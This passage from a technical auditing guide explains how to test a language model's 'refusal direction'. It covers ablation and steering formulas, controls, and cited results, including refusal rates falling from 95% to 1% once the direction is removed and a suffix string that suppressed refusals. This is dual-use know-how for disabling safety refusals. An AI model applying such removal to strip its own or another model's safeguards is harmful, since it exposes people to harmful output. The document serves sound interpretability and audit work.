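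Aamir and Bin Adil ran everything in 32-bit arithmetic to reduce numerical error. An auditor needs a different remedy, because the model being audited is the one customers use, and it may well run at 16 bits or fewer.

The 0.70 threshold for capitulation doesn't apply to refusal. Capitulation is a subtle contrast between two responses to the same question, whereas the prompts in a standard refusal contrast set also differ in topic, so a direction that only tracks topic could easily exceed 0.70. A threshold for refusal is more meaningful on held-out prompts matched by topic.

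Matching within a question is also harder for refusal, because the activation at the last post-instruction token comes before the reply. If an auditor samples several replies to one prompt, that activation is the same for the replies that refuse and the replies that answer. The nearest substitute is a set of close paraphrases, some refused and some answered, but these also differ in wording.

The capitulation study had that problem too, because within each question the two outcomes always came from different kinds of objection. In Qwen2.5 7B, 57% of attention heads in the first layer exceeded their shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third, even though the first layer has barely begun to process the text. An auditor can check for the same problem by running the separation test at an early layer. If the AUROC there is nearly as high as at the chosen layer, wording may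 explain much of the result.

### Comparing a new version with a stored direction

An auditor who saved the refusal direction from an earlier version of a model can compute the direction again in the updated model and take the cosine between the two. This comparison is meaningful only if the developer made the new version by further training the old one. Separately pretrained models don't share a coordinate system, so their directions could have a cosine near zero even if both models refused in the same way.

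Further training routinely changes the direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked it in three models during instruction tuning and found steady drift, fastest near the start. The change depends on the training method as well as the data. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of their base models with three methods, and each method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two.

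The cosine between the old and new directions is a poor guide to how the new version behaves. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three ordinary tasks in sequence, then computed the direction again at the same layer and position. Some runs mixed in examples of refusals and of harmless requests answered normally, and others trained the model to keep its original output scores on those examples.

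| Model | Further training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 1.000 | 72% |
| | tasks only | 0.737 | 15% |
| | tasks and safety examples | 0.718 | 99% |
| | tasks and original scores | 0.976 | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 1.000 | 97% |
| | tasks only | 0.891 | 64% |
| | tasks and safety examples | 0.827 | 100% |
| | tasks and original scores | 0.995 | 98% |

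Two versions of Mistral have almost the same cosine, but one refuses 15% of harmful prompts and the other refuses 99%. A fairly high cosine also does not guarantee that the mechanism has survived. In the Llama version with a cosine of 0.827, removing the new direction stopped only 6% of refusals, compared with 69% in the original model.

The cosine between the old and new directions can be low even when the old mechanism still works. The difference in means contains topic as well as refusal, and training may change only the topic part. If the old difference has a refusal component of 3 and a topic component of 1, and the new one has a refusal component of 3 and a topic component of 6, the cosine is 0.71 although the refusal component hasn't changed. Sampling error also lowers the cosine. To allow for it, the auditor can compute the old direction from one half of the prompts and the new direction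 from the other half, then compare their cosine with the cosine between the two halves' directions within each version.

The best layer or position may also have moved. Chhabra and colleagues found this in a medical version of Llama 2 7B, where the search chose the fifth-to-last token instead of the last. At the new layer, the old direction, the new one and a freshly computed difference in means all separated harmful from harmless prompts less well than in the original model. Strengthening the old direction at that layer still cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, while strengthening the new direction cut it only to 25%.

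If refusal depends on several directions, training may change the mixture of them that the difference in means picks up. The difference-in-means vectors from before and after training can then have a low cosine similarity even though they lie in the same subspace. *RefusalGuard* (2026) therefore estimates a set of directions in each version of the model and measures the angles between the subspaces they span.

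The auditor should test what the stored direction does in the new version. They should also extract the direction again, first with the old prompts, layer and token position, and then with a full search. The auditor then projects the new version's held-out prompts onto the stored and new directions, compares $d'$ with the old version's, and runs the removal and addition tests with each direction. If the stored direction still passes, the old finding holds for the new version, whatever the cosine similarity between the stored and new directions. If only the new direction passes, the model still has a working refusal direction, but the stored one is out of date. If neither passes and the model still refuses, it may be refusing through another mechanism.

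## Testing what happens when the direction is removed

The removal test checks whether a direction that separates the prompts also affects refusals. The auditor sets the activations' component along the direction to zero while the model replies and counts how many prompts the model refuses.

### The operation

For an activation $x$ and a direction $r$ of length one, removal gives

$$x' = x - r(r\cdot x)$$

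The formula subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along $r$. For example, let $x = (3, 1, 2)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The projection of $x$ on $r$ is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so we subtract 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0). That leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose projection on $r$ is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0. The third entry stays the same because the third entry of $r$ is 0.

Reversing the sign of $r$ gives the same result, so this test can't show which way the direction points. But if a programming error doubled the length of $r$, the formula would subtract four times the correct amount and leave a projection of −7.8. The auditor can catch this by logging the projection after the intervention, which should be zero apart from rounding.

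### Every layer or only a few

Arditi and colleagues remove the direction at every token position, including those of generated tokens, both at the start of each layer and between attention and the MLP. Otherwise, later parts of the model could write it back. Jalal-Kamali used all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B for the same reason. Changes in the model's behaviour are easier to attribute to the direction if the model can never represent it.

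Removing the direction at only a few layers tests where the model uses it. In an online discussion of the 2024 work, a co-author reported trying this on Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers. Removal before about layer 14 or after about layer 17 made little difference, while removal at layers 14 to 17 alone was roughly as effective as removal everywhere. The model seems to use the direction within that narrow band of layers. But another participant, working with other Qwen models, saw only a minimal effect from removing it at one to three layers.

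If removing the direction at only a few layers doesn't reduce refusals, the result is ambiguous, because the auditor may have picked the wrong layers. The main test should therefore remove the direction at every layer. This alters the model in many places at once, which makes side effects more likely and controls more important.

### Results in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues ran the test on the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. With the direction intact, the 13 models refused nearly all of them. Removing it lowered the refusal rates, and Llama Guard 2 marked many more of the replies as unsafe.

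The study charts most of these results but gives exact figures for Llama 3 8B. Removing the direction reduced the share of replies that phrase matching counted as refusals from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe from 97% to 15%.

Using both scores helps because phrase matching can miss refusals in unusual words. At least 14 of the 100 replies after removal were safe but contained no listed refusal phrase. Some may have been refusals, and others harmless attempts at an answer. If Llama Guard 2 labelled every reply correctly, the refusal rate would still have fallen from about 95% to about 15% even if all of them were refusals.

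Removing the direction might also reduce refusals simply by preventing the model from writing its usual refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues checked this by removing the direction from Llama 3 8B and asking it to repeat one of its own refusal sentences, which it did word for word. This is only one example, but an auditor could easily run the same check.

### Side effects

To see whether removal damaged the models' general abilities, Arditi and colleagues ran six standard benchmarks on copies of the models with a mathematically equivalent change. Averaging their published scores over the 13 models gives these changes, in percentage points:

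| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| ARC | Science questions | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 |

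Most of the changes outside TruthfulQA are too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions are Qwen 7B, which did significantly worse on MMLU and GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which did significantly worse on MMLU and WinoGrande.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a good answer often resembles a refusal. In one example, a question assumes that the government is hiding the truth about alien spacecraft. Llama 3 8B normally corrects the assumption, but with the direction removed it offers reasons for the cover-up. The direction therefore seems to affect some corrections of false premises as well as outright refusals. An auditor who finds the same pattern should report it and not claim that the direction controls only refusal.

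The researchers also measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actual next tokens in a text. Removing the direction raised the loss on Llama 3 8B's own normal replies to harmless instructions from 0.195 to 0.213, which means the typical token in those replies became about 1.8% less probable. On a random sample of harmless instructions, the replies with and without the direction were almost indistinguishable, and many were identical.

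Removing a direction can do far more damage that a count of refusals would not reveal. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied how models from Chinese and Western developers handle politically sensitive questions. When he intervened on a political direction in Qwen3-8B, outright refusals disappeared, but 39% of the 96 responses described the wrong event (Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, for example), another 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. The same kind of intervention produced no wrong events in three other models. Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's political direction also carries factual knowledge.

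The auditor should test the model on harmless prompts with checkable answers, both before and after removing the direction. Some prompts should be close to the refused topics, such as questions about how vaccines work or how banks detect fraud, because removing the direction is most likely to damage those answers.

The test is whether the answers are still accurate and helpful, since almost any intervention changes the wording. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions, removing a random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but it hardly changed the number of clarifying questions.

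### How much text to generate

A few dozen tokens usually show whether an ordinary chat model has refused, so the auditor can stop each reply to a harmful prompt there to limit how much harmful text the test produces. Once someone has checked the scoring, the auditor needs only the labels and has no reason to keep the replies.

Short replies miss problems that appear later, such as repetitive loops. The auditor can look for those in long replies to harmless prompts, where the text poses no risk. A model can also start to answer and then refuse, so longer replies are also worth generating for a small sample of harmful prompts inside the secure environment. Reasoning models need enough tokens to reach the final answer.

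### Control directions

The auditor repeats the test with control directions, because if removing any direction at all made the model refuse less, the test would show only that refusal is fragile. The simplest control is a random vector. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of when models decline to answer, drew each entry of the vector from a normal distribution and scaled the result to length one. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between such vectors and the study's abstention direction was 0 ± 0.02.

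Removing random directions usually has little effect, but there are exceptions. Winninger (2026) tested this on Qwen3 models in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, removing as many as ten random directions left the refusal rate exactly the same. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 22% to 45%. Without this control, an auditor could have attributed a rise of that size in the small model to the removal of the refusal direction.

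*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found another exception, for a different behaviour. It measured how much more often a model claims a reply as its own when it wrote the reply than when someone else inserted the opening words. Removing the refusal direction narrowed this gap more than removing any of ten random directions did in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models, but in Qwen3-14B, removing random directions narrowed it by a comparable amount.

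One random direction is too few for comparison. Using 20 gives the auditor a simple test, because a refusal direction that was no different from the random ones would have the largest effect of the 21 only about 5% of the time.

Another weakness of random directions as controls is that removing one usually changes the activations far less than removing the refusal direction, even though both vectors have length one. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the activation's length, or 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions. Epifantsev and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.34 between the refusal direction and Llama 3.1 8B's activations on openly harmful prompts. Removing the refusal direction from those activations would therefore change them about 22 times as much as removing a random one.

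A better control is an unrelated direction that makes up a similar share of the activations. One option is the difference in means between two harmless topics, and another is a direction computed from shuffled labels. Shuffling works best among harmless prompts only, because a random split of a mixed contrast set rarely balances harmful and harmless prompts exactly, and any imbalance puts some of the refusal direction into the control.

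*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) matched its controls even more closely, though it added directions instead of removing them. One set of control vectors had the same length as the real one, another came from shuffled labels, and a third disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three controls had effects near zero. For a removal test, the auditor could choose unrelated directions whose removal changes the output on harmless prompts about as much as removing the refusal direction does.

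### What one set of controls showed

Frank's study has one of the larger sets of controls on refusal. He tried directions for sentiment, formality and random noise at six layers each, which makes 18 conditions per model, in five models. He reports the largest change under any control in percentage points. Converted to numbers of prompts, the results are:

| Model | Prompts | Refused normally | Largest change under any control |
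|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 48 | 2 | 2 |

Frank concludes that the effect is specific to the political direction, because no control changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 points. The changes are small and inconsistent, and the largest of 18 results will look big partly by chance. But the models refused so few prompts that the controls had little room to show an effect. In DeepSeek-R1, a control that stopped every refusal would have lowered the rate by only 4.2 points, which is the maximum change the table lists for that model. Frank calls the change in Phi-4-mini a single prompt flip, but refusals rose from three to seven, a difference of four prompts.

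The comparison with the political direction is also less clear than it seems. Frank writes that removing this direction eliminated refusals in every model, but he also reports that removing a direction computed from the full set of prompts lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, or from 17 prompts to about 13. The largest control effect in that model was a change of two prompts. The much stronger result came from removing a direction computed for a single topic.

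His intervention also differs from the removal test because it multiplies the subtracted component by a strength, and only a strength of 1 leaves a projection of zero. The main experiments on Qwen3-8B used strengths from 2 to 20, which reverse the component instead of removing it, and at 20 the text lost coherence. Some of that model's factual errors may therefore come from the strength of the intervention. An audit should use a strength of 1, because the claim is about what happens when the component is absent.

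These results support using unrelated directions as controls, but they are weak evidence about safety refusals. A safety audit can provide stronger evidence because the model refuses much more often before any direction is removed. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and still refuses 93 after an unrelated direction is removed, the control is informative because refusals could have fallen much further.

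### Keeping everything else the same

Each prompt should go through the model at least three times: with no direction removed, with the refusal direction removed and with a control direction removed. All three runs should use the same numerical precision, system prompt and reply length. They should also use the same code, because Aamir and Bin Adil's intervention software caused loops. An easy way to run the baseline through the intervention code is to set $r$ to the zero vector, so that the formula returns $x$ unchanged.

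Every run uses the same prompts, so the auditor can compare runs prompt by prompt. Jalal-Kamali did this with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose label changed. In one half of the data, removing the fitted direction stopped 14 clarifying questions and started 2. If removal had no effect, each of those 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. In the other half, all 18 changes went the same way, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

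Jalal-Kamali also swapped the two halves, using each prompt once to define the direction and once to test it. This makes good use of a small set of prompts, as long as the layer is fixed in advance.

The auditor should also directly compare the effect of removing the refusal direction with the effect of removing each control. Suppose refusals fall from 95 to 85 with the refusal direction removed and from 95 to 89 with a control removed. The first fall might be statistically significant and the second not, but the difference between 85 and 89 could easily be due to chance.

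### What a positive result allows the auditor to say

Suppose removing the direction cuts the refusal rate from 95% to 5%, every control leaves it at 92% or higher, and the model still writes coherent text and answers harmless questions correctly. The auditor can then say that the model's refusals on these prompts depend on this direction under this intervention. A smaller drop might also be enough, depending on the pass threshold, which He and colleagues built into their certificates.

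The claim may not hold for other languages, kinds of request or system prompts. It also doesn't mean that the direction represents the decision to refuse, or that refusal depends on that direction alone.

### The objection from unnatural activations

The phrase "under this intervention" matters because removing the direction may put the model into states it never reaches on its own. Its behaviour in those states might reveal little about how it normally refuses.

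Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. They call this shift harmless when it doesn't affect the behaviour in question, and pernicious when it activates a normally inactive pathway. In a small network they built, adding a difference in means to one input changed the network's decision only because it activated a unit that no natural input activates.

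Removal can cause the same problem. In a simple example adapted from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), a network has three units. The first and third copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the first unit has no influence on it. For an input of 4, the units are (4, 0, 4) and the output is 4.

Removing the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units, changes the units to (2, −2, 4) and the output to −4 + 4 = 0. Neither of those two units normally contributes to the output. It falls to zero only because the removal pushes the second unit to −2, a value it otherwise never takes. Random controls wouldn't reliably reveal this, because few random directions would activate the same pathway so strongly.

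A direction computed as a difference in means is partly protected from this problem. In this network, the difference between inputs of 4 and 0 is (4, 0, 4), which has no component along the inactive second unit. Removing that direction also brings the output to zero, but for the right reason, since it removes the third unit's signal. The danger is greater when an optimiser chooses the direction for its effect, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues about learned interventions.

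But the protection is incomplete, because the standard test applies a direction from one layer at every layer, and a dimension that varies at layer 12 may be inactive at layer 30. Activity that is normal in one layer can also combine abnormally in the next, as in Grant and colleagues' example.

A related objection is that a projection of zero need not mean that a feature is absent, as Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. If harmless prompts have an average projection of 5, setting the projection to zero moves the activations for both harmless and harmful prompts away from values the model normally produces. They found that removing the component made an RWKV v5 recurrent model write nonsense. When they instead set the component to its average on harmless prompts, the model wrote coherent text.

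Some evidence suggests that removal is less artificial than this in ordinary chat models. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction in Gemma 7B moved activations on harmful prompts towards those on harmless prompts, without moving the harmless ones very far. Subtracting the whole difference in means from every activation reduced refusals about as much, but pushed harmless activations well outside their usual range. In Llama 3 8B, the loss on the model's own normal replies rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with removal and to 0.441 with subtraction.

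They also found that text alone can lower the projection on harmful requests, without any intervention on the model's activations. In Qwen 1.8B, adding a certain string of characters to harmful requests stopped the model from refusing. Its activations then had about the same cosine similarity with the refusal direction as on harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left the similarity high. They tested only one such string on one model. The string also shifted the model's attention away from the request, so the low projection may not be what stopped the refusals.

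An auditor can measure how serious the problem is in the model being tested by checking where zero falls among the projections of harmless prompts. The separation test has already produced these projections at the chosen layer, and the auditor can collect them at other layers too. If zero is within their normal range, removing the direction sets that component to a value typical of harmless prompts. If zero is five standard deviations from their mean, the result needs more caution.

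The auditor can also repeat the test with the component set to its average on harmless prompts instead of zero. In the first example in this section, if that average were 1, the activation would become (2.04, −0.28, 2) instead of (1.44, −1.08, 2). If refusals fall by a similar amount in both versions, the drop is probably not due to the choice of zero. If they fall only with zero, the auditor shouldn't claim that the model's normal refusals depend on the direction.

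This second version wouldn't expose the fault in the three-unit network if the harmless input were 0, because the harmless average would also be zero. Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in a variety of contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their natural range. They acknowledge that small movements can still activate hidden pathways and that no one can test every context. So even a very clear removal result leaves some doubt about the model's normal mechanism.

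## Testing what happens when the direction is added

The addition test checks whether the direction can cause refusals, which He and colleagues certify separately from the effect of removing it. The auditor adds the direction to the model's activations while the model replies to harmless prompts, and counts how many it refuses.

### The operation and its strength

The formula is

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

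where $\alpha$ is the strength. Arditi and colleagues use the raw difference in means for $r$, with $\alpha = 1$. Other researchers scale $r$ to length one and tune $\alpha$ on a validation set.

Adding the raw difference between the average refused and average answered activations is the same operation as adding a unit vector scaled by $\alpha$, but in different units. At the layer and token position where the raw difference was computed, adding it moves the average answered activation exactly onto the average refused one. Suppose answered prompts have an average projection of 2 onto the direction and refused prompts an average of 14. The raw difference then has length 12, and adding it takes the answered average from 2 to 14. A unit vector with $\alpha = 12$ does the same. With $\alpha = 60$, it takes the average to 62, probably far beyond any real prompt.

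Tuned strengths aren't comparable across models, because activations differ in size. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports its main results at a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B-IT and 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor who tunes $\alpha$ should therefore also report it as a multiple of the length of the raw difference.

Arditi and colleagues add the vector only at the layer it was extracted from, whereas they remove the direction at every layer. The residual stream carries the added vector forward, so adding it again at each of 20 later layers would add up to 21 times the intended amount. They add it at every token position, including the user's request and the reply. The natural gap between refused and answered prompts may be quite different at those positions, so even $\alpha = 1$ is not entirely natural. *There Is More to Refusal* varied how often it added a refusal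 vector during the reply and found that less frequent additions needed a larger $\alpha$ for a similar effect.

The sign of $r$ matters when adding the direction, but not when removing it. If an auditor subtracted the two groups in the wrong order, adding $r$ would push the model away from refusing, which would reveal the mistake.

### The test on 100 harmless prompts

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 random instructions from Alpaca. The models normally refused few of them, but with the direction added they refused even harmless requests. The study gives the refusal rates only in a chart. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points.

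Any direction the search selected was likely to pass the final test, because the search had already rejected candidates that failed to increase refusal openings on 32 other Alpaca prompts. The final test still shows that the effect extends to new prompts from the same collection.

In that search, adding the raw difference didn't push every model equally far. The average score after addition was between 1.1 and 2.0 in the six Qwen and Yi models, equivalent to a 75% to 88% probability of a refusal opening. It was at least 2.8, or 94%, in six of the seven Gemma and Llama models. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which barely passed. Testing every model at the same strength can therefore make one model's direction look weaker than another's, when a slightly larger push would have brought its score level with the other's.

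The replies are weak evidence of what the direction represents. When Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, it said that yoga could be dangerous. That reason would fit a direction that represents harm at least as well as one that represents only a decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also caused refusals by adding their harmfulness direction.

### Eleven directions with nearly the same effect

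Directions that differ considerably from each other can all pass the addition test, so passing it does not identify a unique direction. *There Is More to Refusal* added each of its 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama 3.1 8B. The pairwise cosines of these directions range from about zero to 0.92. The test set had 200 prompts in four pools of 50: harmful prompts that the model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, harmless prompts that it refused, and harmless prompts that it answered. WildGuard labelled the responses, with some manual checking.

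To choose the strength, the researchers tried a few values, such as 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60, on separate validation prompts. They picked the smallest value at which the model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts while over-refusal stayed below a chosen limit. That rule suits someone who wants a safer model, but not this check, because over-refusal is the effect the auditor is trying to produce.

The main results use much higher strengths than the rule would suggest. At a strength of 100, Gemma refused 98% to 100% of harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. Llama behaved similarly at a strength of 2.5 for most directions, but the direction for requests with missing information led it to refuse only 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones. The researchers conclude that all the directions act like one control knob, with nearly the same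 trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

When nearly every rate is close to 100%, the directions have no room to differ. The same study's results at lower strengths are more informative. These are the shares of harmless prompts that Gemma refused with five of the directions:

| Prompts that defined the direction | Strength 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
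| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| General safety | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Missing information | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

At a strength of 60, over-refusal ranged from 47% to 100%. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the directions behave almost identically only at high strength, and that their curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength. The trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing does look similar across directions, but this comparison couldn't have revealed a large difference, because Gemma already refused around 94% of harmful prompts at the weakest strength. At 38% over-refusal, it refused 92% to 95% of them with the last two directions in the table and, by interpolation, about 96% with the crimes direction.

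Overlap between the directions could explain much of the result. The missing-information direction has a cosine of 0.40 with the crimes direction, so adding 100 units of it also adds 40 units along the crimes direction. The crimes direction alone produced 66% over-refusal at 30 units and 100% at 60. Interpolating gives about 77% at 40 units, compared with the 88% observed. A direction only partly aligned with the one that causes refusal can therefore pass the addition test if the auditor adds enough of it. This includes a direction contaminated by topic, which might do badly in the removal test.

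The baseline in this experiment is also uncertain. The labels in each pool supposedly match the unsteered model's behaviour, so both refusal rates should be exactly 50% at zero strength, but the study's table for Llama gives 44% and 26%. For Gemma, starting at 50% would mean that a weak push towards refusal roughly halved over-refusal, which is hard to believe. The labels probably don't match what the model did in these runs. An auditor can avoid this problem by running the test at zero strength with the same code, and by counting only refusals of harmless prompts that the model answered in the zero-strength run.

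The controls are inconclusive too. The researchers planned to use random unit vectors and random sets of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They give no numbers for the random feature sets, saying only that the changes in refusal were much weaker and didn't grow steadily with strength. Random vectors are a weak control because they barely overlap with the refusal direction.

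A stricter control is to take another refusal-related direction $d$, remove its component along the tested direction $\hat{r}$, and add the result, $d - \hat{r}(\hat{r}\cdot d)$, scaled to the same length as the vector added in the original test. If this also causes refusals, the tested direction isn't the only one that can cause them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that successful addition alone doesn't establish reliable control by a single direction.

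The 11 directions did differ in the kind of refusal they produced. With the direction for treating the model as a person, Gemma's refusals emphasized that it was an AI without feelings. With the missing-information direction, they included statements that it didn't understand and requests for context. Son and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added their two directions. One increased mentions of what the model couldn't know, and the other increased mentions of safety. The auditor should therefore record the reason given in each refusal. A reply of "I'm not sure what you mean" to a clear, harmless question may count as a refusal, but it is poor evidence that the direction controls safety refusals.

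### Refusal by an unusual route

Like removing the direction, adding a large enough amount of it may change the model's behavior through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a model refuses whenever some component exceeds 20, but no real prompt takes it above 5. Adding 30 makes the model refuse everything, although this component has never caused a refusal in deployment. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which steering acts on a component that has the same value for every possible input.

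That work contrasts steering with an interchange intervention, which replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. In the example, swapping values between prompts could never raise the component's value above 5, so it would never cause a refusal. The auditor would learn that the model doesn't use this route.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) followed Arditi's set-up in three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and traced which connections between the models' parts transmit the effect of an added or subtracted refusal vector. About 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. In two of the models, they also trained vectors by two other methods. The vectors for each model had pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that transmitted their effects overlapped by roughly 90%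 or more. Connections found with one vector also worked for the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

So quite different vectors can cause refusal through much the same mechanism, which fits the result with 11 directions. Cheng and colleagues traced only the effect of steering, so they didn't establish whether an unsteered model also refuses through that mechanism.

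They also found that freezing every attention score, which determines how much each position reads from earlier ones, reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. An ordinary refusal, however, depends on which positions the model attends to. Arditi and colleagues found that the attention heads contributing most to the direction in Qwen 1.8B focus on the user's instruction, where the harmful content is. Adding the vector skips that step, so a pass covers only what happens once the direction is active, not how a harmful request activates it.

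### Removing the direction and restoring it

A sharper test combines removal and addition. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, removed a direction, put back the amount that each prompt originally had, and measured how much of the tendency to refuse returned. They studied models that attach a speech component to a text model, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni. They used 588 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in a synthetic voice and held out 238 pairs, covering four categories of harm, for testing.

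Their measure $G$ compares the model's scores for tokens that usually open a refusal with its scores for tokens that usually open an answer. Higher values mean a stronger lean towards refusing. The procedure for each prompt has four steps:

1. Run the model normally, and record $G$ and the projection $a = \hat{r}\cdot x$ at layer 16 and the last position of the prompt.
2. Remove the direction at layer 16 at every position, rescale what remains to its original length, and record $G$ again.
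3. Repeat the removal, then add $a\hat{r}$ at every position and record $G$ a third time.
4. Calculate the recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{removed}}}{G_{\text{normal}} - G_{\text{removed}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the whole effect returned, and 0 means none did. Removing the direction lowered the average $G$ on harmful prompts from 6.85 to −0.25. The average recovery was 0.950, equivalent to a restored $G$ of about 6.5, while a random control recovered 0.000. In a separate test, adding the raw difference raised $G$ on harmless prompts by 7.24, while adding the random control lowered it by 0.24.

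Removing the direction and then restoring the prompt's original value along it addresses an objection to each of the simpler tests. Removal alone could reduce refusals by damaging the model generally, but that is unlikely to be the cause if restoring this one number brings refusal back. Adding the direction can push the model unnaturally hard, whereas here the prompt determines the amount, so nobody has to tune the strength.

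The 0.950 is less impressive than it looks, however. At the position where Foo and Lee measured $a$, restoring it nearly reverses the removal:

$$x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}\cdot x) + a\hat{r} = x$$

At the measured position, only the rescaling prevents an exact match. The restored amount can be wrong at other positions, but $G$ depends on the next-token scores at the measured position. High recovery was therefore likely from the start, and a random control was unlikely to achieve it.

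Swapping the amounts between prompts would be more informative. For a harmless prompt $s$ and a refused prompt $t$, the auditor sets

$$x'(s) = x(s) - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x(s)) + \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x(t))$$

and does the reverse for the refused prompt. This is an interchange intervention along one direction. Every projection is one that a real prompt produced, and nothing cancels out. If refusals follow the swapped amount instead of the text of the prompt, the evidence is considerably stronger than a high recovery. The auditor has to do this at a single layer, because removing the direction at every layer would erase the swapped amount at the next one.

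The study's prompts also limit what an auditor can conclude from it. The harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones didn't, so the direction partly reflects phrasing. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect of removing it fell from 7.10 to 1.79, slightly below the largest effect (1.89) among eight directions computed from harmless prompts alone.

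$G$ also concerns only the first token. Removal lowered it by between 5.6 and 7.7 in four models, but the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers ranged from 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni to none in DeSTA. An auditor who uses this variant should count written refusals:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{refusals after restoring} - \text{refusals after removal}}{\text{normal refusals} - \text{refusals after removal}}$$

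If a model normally refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, refuses 10 after the direction is removed and refuses 78 after it is restored, then restoration recovers 68 of the 85 lost refusals, or 0.80. This ratio is unreliable when removal has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### What to report

A refusal rate at one strength is hard to interpret, so the auditor should report results across a range of strengths, starting at zero. For each strength, the report should give the over-refusal rate, the same rate for a control direction, the share of incoherent text, and the average projection after the addition. It should also include the natural range of these projections, such as the 5th to 95th percentile for prompts that the model refuses without any intervention.

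Suppose that range is 10 to 18 and the raw difference has length 12, as in the earlier example. The results on 100 harmless prompts might be:

| Strength, as a multiple of the raw difference | Average projection | Refused | Refused with control | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 81 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 26 | 97 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 15 | 38 |

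This would be good evidence, because most of the refusals appear while the projection is still within the range seen on prompts that the model refuses on its own. The last row reflects damage to the model and shouldn't count as evidence against the direction. If the model had refused only 5 prompts at a strength of 1 and 97 at a strength of 2, the auditor could conclude that adding a large amount of the direction causes refusal, but not that the model's own levels of it are enough.

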